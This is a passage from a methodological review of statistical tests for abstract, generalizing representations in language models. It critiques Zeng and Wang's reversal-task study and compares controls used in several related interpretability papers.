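Zeng and Wang apply the Benjamini–Hochberg correction across the 35 dichotomies when they compare sessions with and without inference. In the higher third of the layers, CCGP for context was 0.155 higher in sessions with inference, with a corrected p-value of 0.000219. With 10,000 shuffles, the smallest possible uncorrected p-value is 1/10,001, and the correction multiplies the p-value at rank k by 35/k, so at least 16 of the 35 dichotomies must have had uncorrected p-values of 0.0002 or less. Since CCGP averages exactly 0.5 over all 35, it must also have fallen for some other dichotomies when it rose for context. The result is good evidence that the geometry differed between the two kinds of session, but the small p-value alone doesn't show that the difference was specific to context.

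Zeng and Wang test three groups of layers and several scores separately. *Mega‐analysis methods in ENIGMA*, a guide to combining brain-imaging studies, recommends correcting for the number of measures as well as the number of locations. Testing both CCGP and PS in the example above would require 2,240 tests.

### Choosing the best layer

Many studies report only the layer with the highest score. With four random conditions and all splits, CCGP for tense is perfect in a given layer with probability 1/15, or about 7%. If the 32 layers were independent, at least one would be perfect 89% of the time. Real layers are far from independent, so the true probability is between 7% and 89%.

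The selected score is also too high on average. With eight random conditions and little noise, the best of 32 independent layers would have a CCGP of about 0.9. Even if the 32 layers were equivalent to only four independent ones, the best would average about 0.7.

If researchers choose a layer by its score, they have to report the score from a second design with different words. Choosing the layer on half of the sentences and reporting the score on the other half is not enough, because a high score can come from chance positions of the centroids, which both halves share. Researchers can also report the score in every layer, or repeat the whole search in each null data set.

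*Borrowed Geometry* (2026) gives an example of the last option. In Gemma 4 31B, four attention heads identified by ablation (switching heads off) all ranked in the top 38 of 192 on a measure of text copying. The probability of this under random shuffling was 0.0013. When each shuffle was scored by its best result across three measures and three cutoffs, to account for the search, the probability rose tenfold to 0.0133, which was still significant.

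### How large is the effect?

A small effect can have a small p-value. In a layer that uses 4,096 dimensions evenly, a PS of 0.05 for eight conditions is about seven standard deviations above the null mean, even though the coding directions are 87 degrees apart on average. A two-sided p-value also doesn't show the direction of the effect. Chericoni and colleagues report p < 0.001 both for a CCGP of 0.73 and for one of 0.32.

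It therefore helps to report the score's position between chance and the best attainable value, along with its distance from the null mean in standard deviations. Garg's formula for the share recovered gives this position if the null mean replaces the baseline. Ordinary decoding accuracy can serve as a rough ceiling for CCGP. When Zeng and Wang tested whether context generalizes from one pair of nonsense words to another, CCGP was 0.754 and decoding accuracy was 0.788 in sessions without inference. In sessions with inference, they were 0.850 and 0.862. With a null mean of 0.5, the positions are 0.88 and 0.97. If the position had stayed at 0.88, the higher ceiling alone would have raised CCGP to 0.82. About two thirds of the increase therefore reflects easier decoding, and one third reflects better transfer.

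PS has a ceiling below 1 because noise in the estimated centroids tilts the coding directions. Suppose two partner centroids lie a distance d apart, and each is the average of T sentences that typically lie a distance L from their centroid. In many dimensions, the noise adds about 2L²/T to the squared length of each coding vector but almost nothing to the dot products between them. A true PS of 1 then comes out as

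PS = d² / (d² + 2L²/T)

With L = 5R and d = 1.41R, as in the earlier examples, the ceiling is 0.38 for 15 sentences per condition, 0.8 for 100 and 0.98 for 1,000. Using more sentences therefore prevents a parallel arrangement from scoring low.

The spread over splits shows whether a problem is general or confined to one condition. If one of eight conditions is always misclassified when held out, four of the 16 splits score 0.5, the other 12 score 1, and CCGP is 0.875. However, dividing the standard deviation of the 16 scores by √16 does not give a valid standard error, because the splits share conditions. A confidence interval requires resampling the independent units, such as separate designs.

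### What determines the size of a score?

Wakhloo, Slatton and Chung (2026), in *Neural population geometry and optimal coding of tasks with shared latent structure*, derived a formula for how well a linear readout generalizes. They consider variables that vary continuously, such as the size and position of an object in an image. Each task divides the values of these variables in two, for example into large and small objects. The readout learns the task from p examples, using the difference between the average activations of the two classes as its weights. Averaged over tasks, its error rate on new examples is approximately

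E = (1/π) · arctan √( π/(2p·c²·PR) + 1/f + 1/s − 1 )

Increasing any of the four geometric terms lowers the error. The last two columns of the table show how the earlier results apply to CCGP and PS.

| Term | High when | Effect on CCGP | Effect on PS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| c, correlation with the variables | The variables account for much of the variance (large signal) | Helps, especially with few training sentences | Only raises the ceiling |
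| PR, dimension | Variance is spread over many directions | Helps when noise limits training | Narrows the chance range |
| f, signal–signal factorization | Variables shift the activation at right angles and by equal amounts | Right angles help | None if the shifts are parallel |
| s, signal–noise factorization | Noise avoids the coding directions | Helps | Little with enough sentences |

The terms c and PR matter less as the number of examples grows. Offsetting a halved c takes four times as many examples because c is squared, while offsetting a halved PR takes only twice as many. Adding examples does not remove the errors due to f and s.

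The formula's terms can also offset each other. John (2026) points out in *How the Brain and AI Reuse Old Knowledge in New Situations*, written for Harvard's Kempner Institute, that two very different codes can generalize equally well for different reasons. Wakhloo and colleagues saw this in a small trained network, where some layers raised the dimension and lowered the correlation while the error hardly changed. In a network that tracks the posture of mice, the formula was slightly biased but accounted for 99% of the variance in the measured error. It also predicted readout errors from recordings in monkeys and rats.

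They did not test language models, and the formula does not predict CCGP. The parallelogram from the first section has a PS of 1 and a CCGP of 0.5. Its f is 0.59, which gives an error of 22% even without noise and with unlimited examples. A rectangle with one side three times as long as the other has a similar f (0.61) and error (21%), but its PS and its CCGP with matched splits are both 1. The derivation assumes many variables, so these figures for two are only a rough guide. The errors are similar because f is lower when shifts are unequal as well as when they overlap, whereas only overlap affects CCGP with matched splits.

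A more basic difference is that the training and test examples in the theory come from the same distribution, so the component of truth that reverses under negation counts as noise. If this component is at right angles to the coding directions, it leaves f and s unchanged. The predicted error with many examples then stays low, even in early layers where classifiers trained on affirmative statements fail on negated ones. CCGP requires test sets with different statistics and variables with only a few discrete values, both of which Wakhloo and colleagues list as future extensions.

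## Does the evidence from language models pass these tests?

Zeng and Wang provide the most complete test case. They compute both scores on many models, use a geometric null, and then retrain the models to change their geometry. They claim that inference in a reversal task is associated with an abstract representation of the hidden context in the higher layers. Chance cannot explain their scores, but the prompts and the noise explain several of them, and the main comparison mixes models of very different sizes.

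### The sessions and the scores

Zeng and Wang tested 11 open-weight Llama and Qwen models, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, in 30 sessions each. In each of the two contexts, "left" is correct for two of the four nonsense words and "right" for the other two. Switching contexts reverses all four answers, so a model that has learned the rule needs to see only one reversed answer to get the other three words right. Only 16.2% of sessions met the criterion for inference, which was that the model answered the next new word after each switch correctly more often than chance (a binomial test at the 5% level).

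After each answer, the prompt gains a line with the correct response and its reward, whatever the model chose. The prompt therefore never includes the model's errors, unlike the human task, in which participants received ordinary feedback. This helps the analysis because a model's behaviour cannot change its prompt and both groups of sessions contain the same kind of text.

The table gives the average scores over all the layers analysed.

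| What the classifier reads | CCGP without inference | CCGP with inference | PS without inference | PS with inference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Context, tested on a new pair of words | 0.754 | 0.850 | 0.407 | 0.495 |
| Context, as one of 35 dichotomies | 0.576 | 0.666 | 0.468 | 0.549 |
| Context, before the word appears (35 dichotomies) | 0.884 | 0.911 | 0.598 | 0.702 |
| Which word has just appeared | 0.994 | 0.992 | 0.966 | 0.954 |

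The last row fails the text-only test at once, because the word is in the prompt. The three context rows need separate treatment.

### Could the context scores be luck?

Every session uses new nonsense words, so a chance arrangement of centroids would have to recur across sessions. The CCGP of eight random points has a standard deviation of about 0.19 in one session, but only about 0.03 when averaged over 50 independent sessions. By the formulas derived earlier, random points would have an average PS below 0.2 even in a layer with an effective dimension of only 5.

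Permuting the principal components makes the chance range for PS too narrow, as shown earlier. That would matter for a single session with a PS of 0.2 or 0.3, but much less for averages over many sessions that lie well above the mean of any plausible null.

Before training each classifier for CCGP, Zeng and Wang rescale every principal component to the same variance, which is close to whitening, but they compute PS without this step. CCGP and PS therefore describe different geometries, so comparing them is a less direct check than in the earlier examples.

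### Before the word appears, CCGP is ordinary decoding

The highest context scores come from activations recorded just before the next word enters the prompt. Zeng and Wang sort these activations into eight conditions by context, response and reward. But the response and reward belong to the upcoming trial. The program draws that trial's word at random only after the activations are recorded, so they cannot depend on the response or reward.

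The four conditions within a context are therefore random samples of the same activations. Holding out one condition is the same as holding out a random subset of trials, so CCGP should equal ordinary decoding accuracy. The two are nearly equal, with CCGP at 0.884 and decoding accuracy at 0.895 in sessions without inference, and 0.911 and 0.921 in sessions with it. These scores show that the context is decodable, but they provide no evidence that its representation generalizes.

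PS has the same problem. If the four centroids within each context differ only by noise, all four coding directions are noisy copies of one vector, and the true PS is 1. Zeng and Wang average 15 trials per condition, so by the earlier formula for noisy centroids the observed PS should be d²/(d² + 2L²/15), where d is now the distance between the two contexts. The reported PS values of 0.598 and 0.702 then correspond to noise terms (2L²/15) of 0.67d² and 0.42d². A better signal-to-noise ratio alone would produce this increase, which Zeng and Wang interpret as a more consistent context axis. In that case, PS should approach 1 in both groups with enough trials per condition.

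### After the word appears

Once the word is in the prompt, the conditions differ. Zeng and Wang keep only correct trials, and each word has one correct response and reward in each context, so each of the eight conditions contains one word in one context. A classifier that generalizes across these conditions therefore has to generalize across words.

This design lowers the context score in the 35-dichotomy analysis. Suppose a layer encodes the current word and nothing about the context. Call the words A, B, C and D, and hold out A from the first context and B from the second. The classifier then trains on B, C and D for the first context and on A, C and D for the second. The only difference it can learn is that B goes with the first context and A with the second, and on the held-out conditions this is wrong both times. Of the 16 splits, 12 hold out different words in this way and score 0.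 The other four hold out the same word on both sides and score 0.5. The total is

CCGP = (12 × 0 + 4 × 0.5) / 16 = 0.125

A layer without context information would therefore score 0.125 instead of 0.5. This fits the base models' lower layers, where context CCGP was about 0.29. Ordinary decoding was also below chance there, at 0.346 in sessions without inference. Decoding can fall below chance when two classes contain almost identical activations. If a test set includes more trials of word A from the first context, the training set has more from the second, and the classifier assigns A to the wrong context.

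Word identity therefore cannot have inflated the context scores in this analysis, which supports Zeng and Wang's result. But changes in the score are harder to interpret, because an increase from 0.576 to 0.666 could mean that the context signal grew or that the word signal shrank. When Zeng and Wang removed the directions that code for stimulus, response and reward, the context scores rose, while removing the same number of random directions did not raise them. Some of the context structure was evidently already present but masked by the other variables.

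The word-pair analysis avoids this bias. It trains a classifier to tell the contexts apart on two words and tests it on the other two. Both classes contain the same words, so a layer without context information scores 0.5. CCGP rose from 0.754 to 0.850 over all layers and from 0.814 to 0.916 in the upper third. These are the best figures in the study, and they show a context code that transfers to new words.

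They do not show that the model had to infer much to produce it. A pair such as "baf left" identifies the context, so a text-only classifier can look up the pair in the previous line and be right on every trial except the first after a switch. Blocks last 23.5 trials on average, so its accuracy is about 96%, above every context score in the table. Because the history does not depend on which word comes next, this classifier would transfer to new words just as well.

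This baseline is so accurate that a trained layer has little room to exceed it. An untrained network would probably be too easy to beat, because its nearly uniform attention would average over a long history that mixes both contexts. A better test would make single lines unreliable. If one line in five showed the wrong response, the previous line would identify the context only 80% of the time, while a majority vote over the last five lines would be right 94% of the time within a block. A layer would have to combine several lines to score above 80%.

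As with truth under negation, comparing layers helps to separate what is in the text from what the network computes. In sessions without inference, context CCGP by word pairs, measured before the next word appeared, rose from 0.688 in the lower third of the layers to 0.847 in the higher third. The network evidently processes the history in a way that makes the context easier to decode. But CCGP rose with depth in sessions with inference too, so the increase is not specific to inference.

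### The two groups contain different models

Model size can explain why sessions with inference score higher, while the text cannot easily do so. The share of sessions with inference rose steeply with parameter count (Spearman correlation 0.89 across the 11 models), so large models contributed a disproportionate share of these sessions.

A small calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose a small model has a context CCGP of 0.55 in all 30 sessions and shows inference in two of them, while a large one has a CCGP of 0.72 in all 30 and shows inference in 15. Neither model's geometry changes when it infers. The pooled averages are

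with inference: (2 × 0.55 + 15 × 0.72) / 17 = 0.70

without inference: (28 × 0.55 + 15 × 0.72) / 43 = 0.61

The gap of 0.09 matches the one reported for the 35-dichotomy analysis. It is uncertain whether the real models differ this much. Context CCGP tended to increase with model size (correlation 0.49), but the trend was not significant with only 11 models (p = 0.12).

Zeng and Wang test the gap by shuffling the labels "with inference" and "without inference" across all sessions. This treats sessions from a 0.5-billion-parameter model and a 72-billion-parameter model as interchangeable, so a difference between models can produce a tiny p-value. Shuffling the labels only among sessions of the same model would fix this, but it might leave little data. At most 53 sessions have inference (16.2% of no more than 328), and models with no such sessions would drop out.

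Session length could add a smaller bias. Sessions have 10 to 16 blocks, and so 9 to 15 switches. With 9 switches, a model must answer 8 of the 9 critical trials correctly for the session to count as showing inference. With 15 switches, 12 correct answers are enough. A model whose true accuracy is 80% would pass 44% of the time with 9 switches and 65% of the time with 15. Context CCGP also rises during a session in the higher layers, so longer sessions may both have higher CCGP and pass more often.

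The controls in the extended analyses do not settle these points. The gap remained when Zeng and Wang removed the features most strongly tuned to context, response or reward, and when they matched the lengths of the activation vectors. Therefore, neither a few dominant features nor a difference in overall magnitude caused it. They report no text-only or untrained baseline and no version of the main comparison within single models.

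The error analysis comes closest to a within-model comparison. In sessions with inference, the context geometry was weaker on error trials than on correct ones, particularly in PS. Both kinds of trial come from the same sessions, so model size cannot explain the difference, but the prompt could. Accuracy falls to almost zero on the first trial after a switch, when every recent line of the prompt still indicates the old context. An activation that accurately reflects the text will then look wrong when a researcher labels it with the new context.

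The human study that Zeng and Wang take as their benchmark suggests a better design. *The shape of our thoughts* describes the study, which recorded more than 3,000 neurons in 17 patients and found an abstract representation of context in the hippocampus when the patients performed inference. The same geometry appeared whether patients had worked out the rule themselves or had received verbal instructions. An experiment on a language model could likewise put an explanation of the task at the start of half the prompts. The same model would then supply sessions of both kinds, and the added text could not reveal which context was active because it would be identical in both.

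### Training on the task

In the first of two training experiments, Zeng and Wang fine-tuned the models on sequences from the same task with different nonsense words. They trained small added matrices, left the original weights fixed, and computed the loss only on responses and rewards. The share of sessions with inference rose from 16.2% to 76.1%. Over all layers, decoding accuracy for context rose from 0.750 to 0.869, CCGP from 0.591 to 0.666 and PS from 0.481 to 0.638.

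This is stronger evidence than the comparison between sessions because it compares the same models before and after training on the same kind of prompt. Neither model size nor a cue in the text can explain the change, so learning the task made the context representation more regular.

These results do not show that the regular geometry produced the better answers. Training could have improved the two separately, or the geometry could be a by-product of learning to answer. The results also do not show which part of the training mattered. A useful control would keep the format and the nonsense words but reverse each word's correct response at its own random time, so that a model could not infer one word's reversal from another's. If fine-tuning on those sequences raised the context scores just as much, practice with the format would be enough to explain the increase.

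### Training on the geometry

The second experiment addresses whether parallel coding leads to inference or the reverse. Zeng and Wang trained the models with a loss that rewards parallel coding directions for context, response and reward, instead of the usual text-prediction loss. The share of sessions with inference rose from 16.2% to 43.2%, and accuracy on the first critical trial after a switch rose from 0.45 to 0.63.

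The effect depended on where the loss was applied. Training the higher third of the layers raised accuracy by 0.21, and training the middle third raised it by 0.17. Training the lower third raised it by only 0.05, which was not significant. The test treated each model's average gain as one observation. If it included all 11 models, the smallest possible corrected p-value was 0.0039, so the reported 0.0052 for the middle and higher layers means that nearly every model improved.

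The improvement is therefore real and consistent, but its cause is less clear because the loss uses more than geometric information. It uses activations from after the word appears but before the response, and groups them by the true context and the correct response. The model has to produce that response next, so the training labels include the answer.

An example shows how training can put the answer into the weights. Suppose "left" is correct for "baf" and "right" for "teq" in the first context, and the reverse in the second. To find the coding direction for response, the loss subtracts the "right" activation from the "left" one. In a layer that encodes only the words, this gives "baf" minus "teq" in the first context and "teq" minus "baf" in the second. These vectors are exactly opposite, which the loss penalizes heavily. To make them parallel, the layer has to represent the correct response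 regardless of the word shown, which the model also needs in order to answer correctly. The loss doesn't include the words "left" and "right", but a model that already answers most trials correctly has a direction that leads to each of them, and training can strengthen these directions.

Running the same loss with shuffled conditions would help separate the explanations, but Zeng and Wang do not report such a control. One way to shuffle is to assign the eight labels to individual trials at random, which would make all eight averages nearly equal and leave the loss with nothing systematic to learn. Inference should then stay near 16%, and if it rose anyway, any retraining of this kind would be enough to raise it. This control is weak for the same reason that a label shuffle is a weak null for CCGP.

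Moving whole conditions is more informative. Trials keep their true conditions, but the loss arranges the eight conditions differently on the corners of a box. There are 8! = 40,320 ways to place them, and a box has 48 symmetries that leave the loss unchanged, so there are 840 distinct arrangements. These can be sorted by whether context and response each form one of the three axes:

| Context is an axis | Response is an axis | Arrangements |
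| --- | --- | --- |
| Yes | Yes | 8 |
| Yes | No | 64 |
| No | Yes | 64 |
| No | No | 704 |

The true arrangement is one of the first eight. If the gain comes from an abstract context, arrangements that keep only context as an axis should improve inference, and those that keep only response should have little effect. If the hidden answer labels explain the gain, the opposite should happen. If arrangements with neither axis work as well as the true one, the model only needs to distinguish the eight conditions, and parallel coding directions are irrelevant.

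Directly changing the activations avoids the labels' influence on training. *Emergent Structured Representations Support In-Context Inference in Large Language Models* isolates a set of directions in the intermediate layers that become more closely aligned across contexts as the prompt includes more examples. Restoring activity along these directions recovered performance on corrupted prompts, and removing it significantly reduced performance. In the reversal task, one could replace the context component of an activation with one from a prompt in the other context and check whether the model's answer reverses for words not used to find that component.

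### Other language model studies

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, report some of the highest PS values for a language model. They showed Llama-3-70B between 1 and 120 examples of the format, then gave it a description such as "Earth's natural satellite" and asked for the word. For each pair of concepts, they took the vector from one to the other under one set of examples and computed its cosine with the corresponding vector under another set. The average PS was 0.840 between representations formed after one example and after 120, and 0.974 between those formed after 24 and after 120.

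Random points would score about zero, so chance is not a concern, but the text-only baseline is. Each concept keeps its description while the examples change. If each representation were just a sum of random word vectors, the examples would add the same vector to both concepts and cancel in the subtraction, making the parallelism score exactly 1 whatever the words mean. The increase from 0.840 to 0.974 shows that additional examples disturb the representations less and less, but not that the model has abstracted a concept from its wording.

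A stricter split would change the description as well as the examples. Xu and colleagues already had the material for this, because they tested the model on alternative descriptions written by GPT-3.5. Its accuracy was 83% on these and 89% on the originals. They also used FastText, a set of static word vectors, as a baseline, but for a different claim. The model's representations had a correlation of 0.78 with human similarity ratings, compared with 0.46 for FastText. This is good evidence that the model's representations capture more about meaning than static vectors do, but it doesn't address the parallelism.

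In *How are linear representations learned?*, Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026) studied how coding directions become parallel during training. Most of the work is theoretical, but they also measured 18 translation directions, such as English to Spanish, in the last layer of Gemma 4 E2B, a small open model, using 80 word pairs for each direction. The average cosine between the difference vectors was only 0.207, yet a classifier trained on 40 pairs identified the language of the words in the other 40 with an accuracy of 0.944.

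The two figures are compatible because the classifier pools many pairs. If 40 vectors of length 1 have an average pairwise cosine of 0.207, their mean has a squared length of 0.207 + 0.793/40 = 0.227. A new difference vector then has an expected cosine of 0.207/√0.227 = 0.43 with the mean direction, about twice its expected cosine with a single vector. A classifier can therefore generalize well despite a low PS when the training set contains many conditions.

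Neither figure separates the effect of the model's processing from that of its input. Yang and colleagues fed in each word alone, and spelling often reveals the language, most obviously for Chinese or Arabic. A classifier that sees only the letters might do as well. French and Spanish, which are spelled more alike, gave an accuracy of 0.850. Because the words of each language may form a cluster, the differences between mismatched translations could also be fairly parallel, as they were for mismatched countries and capitals in word2vec. Shuffling the translation pairs would test this. The Gemma experiment has neither a baseline nor a null model, although the same paper uses a permutation null for its recordings from monkeys' visual cortex.

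A network's PS can rise when the network does less computation, so a higher PS is not always a sign of more processing. When Yang and colleagues removed the nonlinear step from Gemma's last feed-forward layer, the average cosine rose for all 18 translation directions, from 0.207 to 0.242 on average, and the classifier's accuracy rose slightly to 0.953. Their theory predicts the higher cosine, because common nonlinear functions make coding directions less parallel.

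They also give a formula in which the error on a new condition always falls as the cosine rises, and they relate it to CCGP. But the formula centres the test data on its own midpoint, which makes the test easier than CCGP, as in the parallelogram example.

A decoder can also be trained on one story and tested on another. *Charting trajectories of human thought using large language models* (2025) did this with language-model embeddings of stories that people told. Decoders trained on the order of events in Cinderella partly recovered the order of events in accounts of a routine. Changing the story removes most of the shared content words, but words such as "first" and "finally" could still indicate the order in both, so it would help to repeat the test without them.

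The best controls for the input come from studies that use scores other than cross-condition generalization and parallelism. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) gives models sequences from a hidden Markov model, a process whose hidden state changes step by step and determines how likely each symbol is. It tests whether activations encode the probabilities that an ideal observer would assign to the hidden states. It also compares this observer with observers that see only the last few symbols, and finds that the activations contain more information than correlations between neighbouring symbols provide. The reversal task needs the same comparison. The study also trains probes on sequences from one process to predict the beliefs appropriate to another. Since some transfer is guaranteed when the beliefs are similar, it compares the probes' success with how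 well the two sets of correct beliefs predict each other.

*Represented Is Not Computed* (2026) uses two of the baselines described earlier. It trains a small transformer to find a digit of a number N written in base B, and probes for intermediate results such as a power of B. It compares these probes with a linear regression on the raw inputs, which explained only part of their success, and with probes of the same networks before training. Blum and colleagues build a baseline into their score, which measures how similar a fact's representations are in two languages relative to those of different facts in the same language. Similarity due to shared wording therefore lowers the score. In their small networks, the score had a correlation above 0.95 with accuracy across languages.

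The table compares the controls in five of these studies.

| Study | Score | Null models and baselines | What differs between the two sides of the test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zeng and Wang | CCGP and PS | Permutation within conditions | Conditions, or pairs of nonsense words |
| Xu and colleagues | PS | None for PS | Examples in the prompt |
| Yang and colleagues | Average cosine, probe accuracy | None for Gemma | Word pairs |
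| *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* | Probe R² | Observers that see only the last few symbols | Parameters of the hidden process |
| *Represented Is Not Computed* | Probe R² | Regression on the inputs, untrained networks | Individual examples |
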